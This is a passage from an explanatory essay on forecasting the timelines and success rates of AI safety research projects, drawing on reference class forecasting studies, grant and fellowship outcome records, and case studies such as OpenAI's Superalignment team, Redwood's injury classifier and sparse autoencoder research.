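Besides setting budgets, a funder could use the uplift to reject projects that no longer look worthwhile at the higher cost. Jenkins, Olasehinde-Williams and Baurzhan (2022), in *Is there a net economic loss from employing reference class forecasting*, examined how this would have affected 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank and built between 1975 and 2015. It would have stopped some projects that lost money, but also some good ones that were worth more than the losses it prevented.

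The reason seems to be that the planners had misjudged the benefits as well as the costs. Errors in a project's estimated value were strongly related to errors in its estimated benefits and only weakly related to errors in its estimated costs. If a dam's benefits will be much larger than planners expect, raising only its cost estimate makes the forecast of its value worse.

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) examined the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that underestimating difficulties can lead people into projects that turn out well. It found that 75% of the projects did better than expected, with gains of $11.3 billion against losses of $2.3 billion on the rest. The World Bank had chosen to finance all of these projects, so the share of good ones was probably higher than among all the proposals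 it received.

The same problem could be worse in research if a few successes carry most of the value. Suppose a funder is considering ten grants of $150,000. Nine would produce $50,000 of value each, and one would produce $3 million. After applying uplifts, the funder rejects three ordinary projects and the exceptional one. This saves $600,000 but gives up $3.15 million in value, a net loss of $2.55 million, even though rejecting the three ordinary projects was right.

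An ambitious project is also likely to have a large uplift, because few teams have done anything similar and those that tried probably ran late. Funders can still use the uplift to set dates and budgets. But before they use it to reject a project, they should correct the estimate of what the project could achieve as carefully as the estimates of its time and cost.

### Choosing the class

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the difficulty with a publisher forecasting a book's sales. The publisher could compare the book with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type. The broadest group has the most data, but its books may be too different from one another. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one might sell far more or fewer copies than any of them.

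The choice of comparison projects can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. The Department for Transport's study gives schedule overruns for 1,318 IT projects from around the world and separately for the 36 British ones. The table applies both sets of figures to the invented 26-week plan.

| Reference class | Median overrun | Length at the median | Overrun that eight in ten stayed within | Length for eight in ten |
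|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,318 IT projects worldwide | 0% | 26 weeks | 58% | 41 weeks |
| 36 British IT projects | 51% | 39 weeks | 140% | 62 weeks |

With the first class, the researchers can keep their plan and have an even chance of finishing on time, but with the second they need 13 more weeks. The British projects may have been harder, their planners may have been more optimistic, or the data may have come from a different kind of project. Neither class is obviously right for an AI safety project. The department's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* found that the study's recommendations may not suit smaller projects, because most of its data came from large, complex ones.

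People who want a project to go ahead can take advantage of this freedom. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) describes how the planners of a tram line in Edinburgh classed it as a standard civil engineering project. In their data, that class consisted of three road projects and gave an uplift of 44%. The planners cut this to 24%, arguing that they were managing their risks well. They later dropped the uplift and relied on a 15% allowance based largely on experts' judgments, which they said gave them a 90% chance of staying within budget.

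The tram cost 52% more than planned. Government guidance at the time included a class of 46 rail projects and recommended adding 57% to the cost estimate for an eight-in-ten chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg helped to write that guidance, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the planners had access to it before they made their choice.

The simplest protection is to write down the rule for choosing the class before looking at the ratios. The two invented researchers might decide to include every project that trained a classifier on a model's internal activity, had one to four people and planned to last less than a year. A later adjustment also needs evidence. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) states the method's starting assumption that a new project will do no better or worse than similar past ones. Flyvbjerg would accept a lower uplift only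 if managers can show that they estimate significantly better than their predecessors did. Believing that the team is strong isn't enough, because earlier teams probably believed the same about themselves.

A forecaster can also use a broad class but give more weight to the projects most like the new one. Cantarelli and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including one in which experts judge the similarity. Suppose that, of the ten invented projects, the five with ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.5 trained probes, and the other five did different machine-learning work. If the researchers count each probe project three times and the others once, the median rises from 36 weeks to 40, and the eight-in-ten length from 49 weeks to 62.

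The drawback of this weighting is that the forecast now depends more on fewer projects. By a standard formula for weighted samples, these ten provide about as much information as eight equally weighted ones. Counting a project three times is also a judgment, and the researchers should make it before they see the ratios. In one experiment in the review, similarity weighting beat regression models, but the evidence is still limited.

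### Combining the record with knowledge of the project

An experienced researcher may know something about the plan that the record of past projects doesn't include, such as that the team already has most of its dataset. In Kahneman and Tversky's procedure, the researcher uses this knowledge to make an estimate, then moves the estimate toward the average for similar projects. The adjustment is larger when the outcome is harder to predict.

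In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books sell 4,000 on average. The editor can pick the better seller from a pair of books 80% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so they convert the 80% to a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction, which gives 0.6. The corrected forecast goes 60% of the way from the class average to the editor's estimate:

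$$4{,}000 + 0.6 \times (12{,}000 - 4{,}000) = 8{,}800$$

A Bayesian combination does something similar but weights each forecast by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation. A forecast that usually misses by half as much gets four times the weight. If the record of similar projects gives an average of *μ* with a standard deviation of *τ*, and someone who has studied the new project estimates *x* with typical errors of *σ*, the combined estimate is:

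$$m = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + x/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

For the ten invented projects, the average is 43 weeks and the standard deviation about 20. Suppose a colleague who has run several such projects studies the plan and expects it to take 30 weeks, and that her past estimates have typically been off by 10 weeks, about equally often in each direction. Her estimate gets four times the weight of the record:

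$$m = \frac{43/400 + 30/100}{1/400 + 1/100} \approx 33 \text{ weeks}$$

The combined forecast has a standard deviation of about 9 weeks, slightly smaller than hers alone. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, but overruns have a long upper tail, so a careful forecaster would do the same calculation with the logarithms of the ratios. The formula also assumes that the two forecasts are independent. If the colleague had looked at the ten past projects before choosing 30 weeks, the calculation would count those projects twice.

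The formula also assumes that neither estimate is biased. If the researchers enter their own 26-week plan instead of the colleague's 30-week estimate, with the same typical error of 10 weeks, they get 29 weeks. Only three of the ten past projects would have finished within the equivalent time. Averaging removes only part of the plan's optimism, which the record was meant to correct.

Overconfidence can also skew the answer. If the colleague says she is usually within 5 weeks, her estimate gets 16 times the weight of the record, and the answer falls to 31 weeks. Kahneman and Tversky report that when people give ranges they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside more than a quarter of the time. The colleague's typical error should therefore come from how accurate her past forecasts were, not from how sure she feels.

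Even good knowledge of a project narrows the range of likely outcomes less than people expect. Kahneman and Tversky calculate that, under standard assumptions, if predictions have a correlation of 0.40 with outcomes, the range for one case should be 92% as wide as the range for its class. The students' predictions in the thesis study had a much higher correlation, 0.77, but that would still leave a range 64% as wide.

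A 2014 paper by Robert Bordley found that a Bayesian combination of a reference class and a model of the project had smaller forecast errors than either alone. The Department for Transport's study describes this as a test on eight car-manufacturing cases, while Cantarelli and colleagues say it used simulated decisions. Either way, it is weak support for using the method on research.

### With only five comparable projects

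Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend at least 20 to 30 past projects to start with, but a small AI safety team will rarely find that many. According to the Department for Transport's study, any data is better than none. A team can still use five projects to correct a plan, as long as it doesn't infer too much from them.

Suppose the two researchers find only the five probe projects, with ratios of 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.5. The median gives a plan of 42 weeks and the mean gives 51. The median is safer here because it depends less on any one project. If the researchers had missed the project with the ratio of 3.5, the plan based on the median would have been 4 weeks shorter, and the plan based on the mean would have been 10 weeks shorter.

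The five projects are much less useful for estimating the worst cases. If the new project is like them, it has a five-in-six chance of staying within the largest ratio, which means finishing within 91 weeks. No calculation can get a reliable 90% figure from so few cases. Even the median is uncertain. There is a 15-in-16 chance that the true median for projects of this kind lies between the smallest and largest ratios, but that range runs from 29 to 91 weeks.

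The researchers can reduce this uncertainty by adding less similar projects at a lower weight. In the earlier example, this gave a median of 40 weeks and an 80% chance of finishing within 62. They should not narrow the class further. If they dropped the slowest project because its lead researcher left halfway through, for example, they would ignore the chance that someone might leave the new project too.

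With so little data, the researchers should give the funder a range and list the five projects behind it. They could propose a 42-week plan, say that 62 weeks is quite possible, and agree in advance what they will drop if the work is running late by week 20. The funder can then check whether the five projects are comparable and add any that the researchers missed.

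## What past AI safety projects delivered

A team can stretch its timeline as the previous section describes only if it knows the planned and actual lengths of similar projects. The main public records of AI safety grants and fellowships don't include both, so a team can't calculate an uplift from them. They do show how often a grant achieved its purpose or a researcher published a paper. A team can use these as base rates of success, but they depend heavily on what the record keeper counted as success.

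### The Long-Term Future Fund's early grants

The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many of them small, for work that might improve humanity's long-run prospects, including AI safety research. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants from the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, at least two years after they were announced. Sempere searched Google and two online forums for what each grantee had produced, and deliberately kept the searches short. Sempere counted a grant as a success if it achieved the purpose the fund gave for making it or, where the plan had changed, something similarly valuable.

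| Sempere's rating | Grants | Share of grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or beat expectations. The share would be 74% if the six grants with very little information all did too. Leaving those six out gives 65%, which is right only if they did about as well as the other 17. Sempere was at first inclined to treat them as failures, but followed up on some and learned that the grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The true share is therefore probably above 48%.

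The range is 41% to 76% when measured by money instead of by number of grants. It is wider because the unclear grants were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with $30,000 for the others.

Sempere's summary was "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than any of these figures, and the review doesn't show how Sempere calculated it. It may include five more grants, worth $195,000, that Sempere left unrated because of a perceived conflict of interest. Including them gives 11 successes out of 28 grants (39%), or 33% of the money, which fits Sempere's range but treats the unrated grants as failures. Sempere found the rate disappointing but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk.

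Of the 17 grants with enough information, six did better than expected and six did worse. Unlike the project timelines in the earlier sections, these expectations don't look optimistic. But Sempere had to infer the fund's expectations from its public write-ups, some of which contained little explanation, and a different reader could have inferred higher or lower ones.

Several of the grants funded work other than research, so the 48% is also not a base rate for research projects. Robert Miles got $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, while noting that nobody knew whether the videos led viewers to become researchers or donors. A community centre in Moscow got $50,000 and did as well as expected, an assessment based partly on the organiser's own account.

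An outsider can't remove such grants and recalculate, because Sempere kept the grant-by-grant ratings private to protect the grantees. Most had taken a reasonable risk, and a mistaken bad review could hurt them.

### ACX Grants

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants, which funds almost anything he thinks could do good, from AI safety to deworming drugs. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (Alexander, 2025) reviews 73 grants individually, 40 from late 2021 and 33 from early 2024. The two rounds cost about $3 million. Most of the evidence comes from the grantees' own reports, with comments from Alexander, who had chosen the grants and was deciding whether to run another round. He gives no overall success rate.

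Alexander got no update from 13 of the 40 older grants (33%) and 4 of the 33 newer ones (12%). Some of his requests had gone to spam folders, so a missing update doesn't prove that a project failed. The Good Science Project, which works on American science funding, sent no update, but he found that its proposals had influenced Congress. For two of the newer grants, he could find no trace of any work. A funder who waits three years will see more of a project's effects but may hear from fewer grantees.

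Plans changed often, which makes the outcomes hard to classify. One team got a grant for software to check the designs of clinical drug trials. The team made its method about ten million times more efficient and showed it to drug regulators, who were encouraging. Then OpenAI released GPT-4, and the team switched to AI safety research. Alexander almost always approves of such switches, but he wonders what the original project might have achieved. Another grantee lost an election and now works on AI policy at a think tank.

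In Seattle, campaigners used a grant to propose approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, which narrowly won, and Alexander asks whether that makes the grant a success. All three of these grants might count as successes under Sempere's rule, which accepts anything of similar value, but none would if the outcomes were compared with the original plans.

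Two grantees returned the money. One was studying how the brain represents the reliability of information, and found that the work would take more than the programme could fund. The other was unable to accept the grant. Neither project delivered its planned work, but both cost the funder far less than a project that spends its whole grant and then fails, a difference that doesn't show in a record listing only success and failure.

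Alexander also found that grantees with recognised credentials usually did better than small, informal start-ups, which disappointed him. The best grantees worked much faster than the others, and people who wrote clear applications tended to do well. When he liked an idea but couldn't see how it would lead to anything beyond an interesting intermediate result, his doubt was almost always justified.

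He drew these lessons after he knew the outcomes, so hindsight may have shaped them. One exception to them is Manifold, a prediction-market company that began as a small start-up and became one of his biggest successes. Lobbying groups impressed him most, but he acknowledges that lobbyists may be better than scientists at sounding successful.

Only a handful of the 73 grants were for AI safety, and several of those paid for advocacy, training or a workshop. The record is more useful for showing how small grants go wrong than for estimating how often AI safety experiments work. It is still growing. Alexander funded 42 of 654 applications in a third round, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025).

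### Research fellowships

Fellowships are closer to the invented probe project, because most fellows do AI safety research for a few months and try to publish it. One of the largest, MATS, pairs about 120 fellows in each cohort with experienced mentors. MATS (2026) analysed its records to improve how it selects people. *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, one part of that analysis, counts how many fellows went on to publish. The table combines fellows who left after the main programme with those who stayed for an extension.

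| MATS cohort | Fellows | Fellows with at least one publication | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 51 | 33 | 65% |
| 6 | 75 | 57 | 76% |
| 7 | 73 | 56 | 77% |
| 8 | 96 | 57 | 59% |
| 9 | 87 | 12 | 14% |

Overall, 215 of the 382 fellows (56%) had published. In cohort 9 the share was 14%, but those fellows had had only about six months to publish, compared with about two years for cohort 6, so the low figure doesn't show that the programme got worse. The older cohorts are a better guide to how many fellows eventually publish, and in cohorts 5 to 7, 73% had.

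This is a base rate for publishing something, which is much easier than getting the result a team hoped for. For the invented project, 73% is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that the write-up will be published, but it doesn't measure the chance that the probe will work.

By late November 2026, the MATS website listed more than 215 publications, with over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59. (The 215 in the table is a number of people, so the match is apparently a coincidence.) The h-index means that 59 of the papers, roughly a quarter, have at least 59 citations each, so a typical MATS paper has been cited much less than the best-known ones.

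MATS also surveyed its alumni in 2025, and 123 answered. It treats the results as an upper bound because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond. This bias was large in cohort 5, where all ten respondents said they had published, compared with 65% of that cohort in the table. It was hard to see in cohorts 6 and 7, where the survey's figures of 74% and 73% are slightly below the table's. The table includes papers from several more months.

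Anthropic's published success rate for a similar programme, its Fellows Program, has changed over time. At launch, Anthropic aimed for every fellow to finish with an authored or co-authored paper. While recruiting for 2026, it wrote that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts had produced papers. By November 2026, the programme had taken more than 200 fellows, and Anthropic reported that over 65% had published work from their fellowship.

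Later fellows may have done worse, but some may have produced papers without publishing them, and those in the newest cohorts may still be writing. Even with a great deal of help, the later figures suggest that a success rate between two-thirds and four-fifths is more realistic than the 100% implied by the launch aim.

That help makes both fellowships an optimistic comparison for an independent team. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and each fellow gets about $15,000 a month for compute, or $60,000 over the four months. The invented project has $10,000 for 26 weeks. MATS is also selective. It made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, and the people it chose might have published without the fellowship.

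MATS had less success using fellows' research plans to predict who would publish. Reviewers scored a plan that each fellow wrote during the programme, and MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares those scores with later publication. In three cohorts of 76 to 100 fellows, the correlations were 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last cohort had barely had time to publish, but the earlier two had. Grant reviewers do a similar job when they assess proposals, usually with less information.

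A statistical model using application data did better. Given one fellow who had published and one who hadn't, it picked the right one 72–78% of the time. MATS tested the model on the same small groups it was built on, so its real accuracy is lower. For the two newest cohorts, the strongest predictor was the applicant's existing publication record. Sempere similarly found that grantees did significantly better if they had already done the kind of work they proposed. Funders may therefore learn more from an applicant's record than from the plan, but those who rely on the record will miss good newcomers.

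### OpenAI's Superalignment team

Grants and fellowships usually have modest goals that nobody outside the programme can check. A few larger research programmes have publicly announced ambitious goals, so outsiders can compare those goals with the results.

In July 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people). It planned to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of compute to have that system do the rest. OpenAI committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called the goal incredibly ambitious and didn't guarantee success. It defined success as a solution that came with evidence that convinced the machine learning and safety community.

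OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, about ten months into a planned four years. The team had published some research, including experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never got close to that share. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more compute.

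Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, gave a similar explanation when he resigned, saying that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources thought the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said it had existed from the start. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and argued for putting more effort into testing models under development than into theories about future ones. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

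The promise about compute was too vague to check while the project was running. According to one of Kahn's sources, nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the total in the fourth year. Under the last reading, a team that had received 1% by May 2024 would have been on schedule. OpenAI had also promised the compute for work on the problem as a whole, and it expected other teams to contribute to that work. The company could have avoided much of the later dispute by stating how many GPU-hours it would provide each quarter and who would get them.

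Nobody found out whether four years would have been enough, so the case is weak evidence about how hard the research was. It belongs with the abandoned projects in a reference class, apparently because the company didn't support it enough rather than because an experiment failed. A forecast based only on the technical steps would have missed that cause.

OpenAI still wants to automate research. In September 2026 it said that, by its own metrics, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment deadline. The new goal covers AI research in general, and OpenAI is again assessing its own progress.

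### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, began its first large project in 2021. It had a language model continue short pieces of fiction and trained a classifier to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. The team wanted a system that, as far as it could tell, never let an injury through. It used fictional injuries as a stand-in for a catastrophic kind of mistake, hoping to learn how to make AI systems avoid such mistakes with extreme reliability.

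For adversarial training, people searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the team trained it on those examples. In May 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood reported that a strict classifier cut the rate of continuations containing injuries on ordinary prompts from 2.4% to 0.003%, with little loss of quality. Adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find a new failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with a software tool and from about 20 to 44 without one.

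These results led to a paper at a leading conference, so the project would count as a success if measured by publications, but it failed at its original aim. Redwood acknowledged this a few months later, writing that the system still made mistakes on randomly chosen text, that adversarial training had not reduced the rate of those mistakes, and that some of the remaining failures were glaring. The team also added a note to its first announcement saying that the tone had been too positive for such weak results.

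Redwood said that poor choices in the training process might explain the result, so it didn't think it had shown that adversarial training can't reach the goal. It described the project as a useful learning experience that produced much less progress than it had hoped for. Similarly, if the invented team's probe fails to transfer and the researchers have tried only one way of training it, they won't know whether the problem was the idea or their version of it.

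Redwood later turned to AI control, the search for safeguards that work even if a model is trying to get around them. Filters on what models write are now used in real products, though with less absolute goals. One of Anthropic's fellows developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) from only a handful of examples, and Anthropic calls this a key component of the safeguards on its released models. The method is meant for responding quickly, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. By 2026, Anthropic was offering fellows mentors in both AI control and robustness to attacks.

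### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Researchers hope each feature will match something a person can recognise, such as a place, a programming error or flattery. If so, safety researchers could check what a model is representing instead of relying on what it writes.

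In October 2023, Anthropic showed that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from a tiny one-layer language model. It said that the next main obstacle to understanding large models was engineering, not science, and this forecast soon held up. In May 2024, Anthropic reported that it had extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

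Anthropic stated the limits of this success at the time. The researchers had found only some of the model's features, and finding all of them with the same method would have taken far more compute than training the model had. They also hadn't shown that the features would make models safer.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to use sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. In March 2025 the team reported that simple linear probes did better. Retraining the autoencoders on chat conversations closed about half the gap. The team thought the autoencoders were missing some of the model's concepts and capturing others unreliably, and it gave this line of research a lower priority.

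The two results are compatible. Anthropic's forecast was about whether the method would scale, while DeepMind tested whether it would beat a method that needs less compute at a useful job. A funder who had given scaling an 80% chance in 2023 would have been right, but would have needed a separate and probably lower figure for usefulness over the alternative. DeepMind's result is also mildly encouraging for the invented project, since the method that won was a probe. But the invented probe still has to be compared with its own baselines, and interpretability researchers had worked on sparse autoencoders for well over a year before this comparison changed a leading team's priorities.

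The work has continued in altered form. Despite giving it lower priority, DeepMind released a new set of autoencoders for its open Gemma 3 models in December 2025. Anthropic's researchers moved on to attribution graphs, which use a related method to trace some of the steps a model takes towards an answer. Anthropic's fellows have released a tool that lets outsiders make such graphs for other models. Whether a forecaster should count this later work as a late success of the same project or as a new project depends on how the original goal was written.

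### Why the famous cases mislead

All three programmes fell short of something their supporters hoped for, but that doesn't show that most AI safety projects do. People know about Superalignment because a famous company made a large promise and then broke up the team. They know how the injury classifier fell short because Redwood published an unusually frank account of it. A project that ends with an unfinished draft and no announcement is unlikely to be used as an example.

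Suppose 100 projects include 10 dramatic failures, 10 dramatic successes and 80 ordinary results. If people write up half of the dramatic projects and 5% of the ordinary ones, a reader will hear of 14 projects. Five of those, or 36%, will be dramatic failures, compared with 10% of all projects. The Standish Group's request for failure stories probably skewed its software figures in a similar way.

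Selection can also make a programme look more successful than it is. Anthropic names six pieces of work as examples of what its 200 or more fellows have published, and naturally chose impressive ones. Someone who judged the programme by those six would expect far too much from the next fellow.

The cases still show how projects can fail. Reading about Superalignment, for example, might prompt a team to check whether it will actually receive the compute it was promised. But to estimate how often such failures happen, a funder needs a list of projects compiled before their results were known.

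### What an outcome database would need

Funders already publish part of such a list. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million from a programme in which chosen experts each get a budget to give away. It shows the date, amount, project and donor for each grant, and often the donor's reasons, but not what happened afterwards. To become a reference class, a list like this would need the fields below, each of which would fix a problem in the records above.

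| Field | Problem it would prevent |
|---|---|
| One entry per project, with all its grants | Manifund's 331 grants went to 201 projects, so counting grants would count some projects several times |
| Type of work, team size and relevant experience | Videos and a community centre raise or lower the success rate for research |
| Original plan: deliverables, weeks, money and GPU-hours | Nobody can calculate an overrun, or tell whether a team did less than it promised |
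| Definition of success, and the chance the team gave it | "20% of compute" can mean several different amounts, and reviewers have to guess what the funder expected |
| Actual start and end dates, and money spent or returned | A cheap early stop looks the same as an expensive failure |
| Changes of plan, with dates and reasons | A switch to different work may count as a success or a failure, depending on who is judging |
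| Result of each main step, including negative results | A publication hides the difference between a method that works and one that does not |
| Uptake (documented use by outsiders) | A completed project looks useful even if nobody used the result |
| Who judged the outcome, and when | Teams revise their own verdicts, and recent projects look worse because they have had less time |

The outcome field should allow "unknown" and "still running". Without them, the person filling it in has to treat silence as failure, as Sempere nearly did, or drop the project from the list. The funder should also create each entry on the day it approves the grant. If it waits until the end, the projects that went quiet will be the easiest to leave out.

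Keeping the entries up to date takes time. Sempere suggested using the reports that grantees already send to their funder, which would make much of the work routine. But grantees may write less honestly if they expect the public to read their reports. A funder could publish the plans, dates and results without names, and give the full entries only to researchers who agree to keep them private. In a field this small, though, readers could often guess which team an entry describes.

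For the invented project, the funder could copy the plan and its stated chances into the entry in a few minutes. If the probe failed to transfer and the team published that finding in week 21, the entry would show a completed write-up, a failed third step, five unused weeks and no full result. The next team planning a probe could use all of these details, whereas a publication count would record only a success.

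## Forecasting the timeline and choosing what to test first

A team without a database of past projects has to forecast its timeline mostly from its own plan. It is better to forecast a distribution, which gives the chance of finishing by week 26, by week 34 and so on, than a single date, which doesn't show how uncertain the steps are. The same estimates help the team decide what to try first, because a failure in week 1 wastes less time than one in week 13.

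### From a list of steps to a range of dates

The team starts by splitting the plan into steps and estimating how long each will take, and it has to say what kind of estimate it is giving. Jørgensen's *The world is probabilistic and skewed* describes a survey that asked software professionals what they had meant by the estimates they had just made. About 37% meant the time needed if nothing major went wrong, 27% the most likely time, 5% a time they had an even chance of beating, and 9% a time they would probably not exceed. The other 22% didn't know or meant something else.

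The two invented researchers avoid this confusion by giving three figures for each step.

| Step of the invented project | Shortest (weeks) | Most likely | Longest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the dataset | 3 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Get a probe to work on a small model | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Transfer it to a large model | 4 | 6 | 17 | 9 |
| Compare it with baselines | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Write up | 6 | 8 | 16 | 10 |
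| Sum | 18 | 26 | 58 | 34 |

The most likely times add up to the original 26 weeks, but the averages add up to 34. The averages are higher because a step can usually run over by much more than it can finish early. The transfer, for example, might take two weeks less than its most likely time or eleven weeks more, so its average is well above the most likely time. The averages assume a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises linearly from the shortest time to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the longest.

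Only the average times for the steps can safely be added together. *When 2 + 2 should be 5* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2022) reports that professionals with experience in estimation also add other kinds of figures, which can make their totals too low or their ranges far too wide. The invented project would take 58 weeks only if all five steps went as badly as possible, and 18 only if all went as well as possible.

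To get the distribution, the researchers can run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random duration for each step from its range, adds up the durations, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of runs that finish by a given week is the estimated chance that the project will finish by then. With the ranges in the table, about half the runs finish by week 34, eight in ten by week 38, and only 2% by week 26. *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), gives a similar example for building a house. The house was scheduled to be finished on 10 February, but the simulation put the chance of meeting that date at about 7%. To be 70% sure of finishing on time, the builder would have had to promise 2 March.

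This simulation treats delays in different steps as independent. In practice, a slow computing cluster could delay several steps. If the delays in the invented project had a correlation of 0.5, the average duration would still be 34 weeks, but the date by which eight in ten runs finish would move from week 38 to about week 40.

Some links between steps raise the average too. Jørgensen gives an example with ten software features and five supporting activities, such as testing. Each feature is most likely to take 10 hours, and each supporting activity is most likely to take 20% as long as all the features together. Adding the most likely times gives 200 hours. The simulated median is 250 hours if the supporting activities vary independently, and 284 if they take longer when the features do.

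Two researchers can save time by working in parallel, but the next step has to wait for whoever finishes last. If each task has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all of them do is 36% for two tasks and 22% for three. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a US Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone had 57 tasks leading into it. The milestone was already five days behind schedule, and a review two months earlier had listed only one risk for the project.

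All these dates assume that the research works. To include failure, the simulation also has to draw success or failure at random for each technical step. Suppose the researchers discover a failure only at the end of a step, then skip the remaining technical steps and write up what they have.

| How the invented project ends | Chance | Average finishing week |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset is unusable | 10% | 15 |
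| No probe works on the small model | 18% | 19 |
| The probe does not transfer | 36% | 28 |
| The probe transfers but loses to a baseline | 11% | 34 |
| Full result | 25% | 34 |

The average finishing date is now week 27, very close to the original plan, and the project has about a 40% chance of ending by week 26. But almost all of those early endings are failures, and the chance of having the full result by week 26 is less than 1%. A funder who asks only when the project will end could be badly misled by an accurate answer. It would be better to ask how likely everything is to work, and how long the project will take if it does.

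### Do splitting and logging make estimates better?

The evidence on splitting a project into steps is mixed. In Jørgensen's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, seven teams from one company each estimated two completed or nearly completed projects, one as a whole and one step by step. On the first project, the estimates were off by an average of 45% when teams estimated the whole and 23% when they estimated step by step. On the second, the average errors were 55% and 31%, respectively.

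That is a large difference, but it comes from only 14 estimates, and two earlier studies of software estimation reached different conclusions about whether splitting helps. The teams' discussions suggest one reason, which is that estimating a project as a whole seemed to work only when someone remembered a very similar one. AI safety teams often have no such project, which favours splitting, though the evidence is thin.

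Outside software, *Backward planning* cites cases where splitting a task into parts helped and cases where it didn't. Splitting seems to help less when the task has few parts, the parts are easy, or the work is far in the future. Making a detailed plan can even increase optimism. Huang (2021), in *Unpacking Planning Fallacy*, had online workers break up a to-do list and found that this didn't reduce the planning fallacy.

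*Backward planning* tested a different remedy, starting from the finished task and listing the steps in reverse. In four experiments, people who did this predicted later finishing dates than people who planned forwards. In the one experiment that recorded when people finished, their predictions were also less biased. Planning in reverse probably helps by drawing attention to interruptions and competing demands. People are usually better at predicting how long they will work on a task than when they will finish it, so a researcher who correctly estimates ten days of work can still miss the date by a month because of teaching or illness.

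Splitting a project doesn't fix overconfidence. The seven software teams gave a range with each estimate and were 86% sure, on average, that it contained the true figure, but only 43% of the ranges did. The share was the same whether or not the teams had split the project. The simulated 38 weeks for the invented project is probably too short, because it depends on the researchers' own ranges. The ten past projects used earlier for the outside-view correction gave 49 weeks for the same eight-in-ten chance.

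A team can set more realistic ranges by using its own past errors. Jørgensen describes an experiment in which 19 software teams estimated a project that had just started. Some set their ranges as usual, while others first wrote down how far off estimates for similar projects had been. The second group's ranges were much more realistic, and two repeats in companies confirmed the result. The calculation is the same as for an uplift, except that the reference class is the team's own tasks.

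This requires a log of estimated and actual times. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt keeps one every day, splitting his work into tasks of 20 minutes to two hours. He reports that with practice his estimates are off by about 30% on average, with some much larger misses, and thinks others could improve within a few weeks. This is one person's experience with short tasks, but a log takes little time to keep and gives a team data that nobody else has.

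### Which step to test first

The order of a project's steps has little effect on how long the project takes if it succeeds, but a large effect on how much work is wasted if it fails. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (Steinhardt, 2018) considers projects in which every part has to succeed. Steinhardt used to begin with the easy parts, then often hit an obstacle in the hard part that forced him to scrap the whole plan. His rule is to start with whatever gives the most information per unit of time, which isn't always the hardest part, because a part can be hard only because it takes a long time. He gives two ways to calculate this rate.

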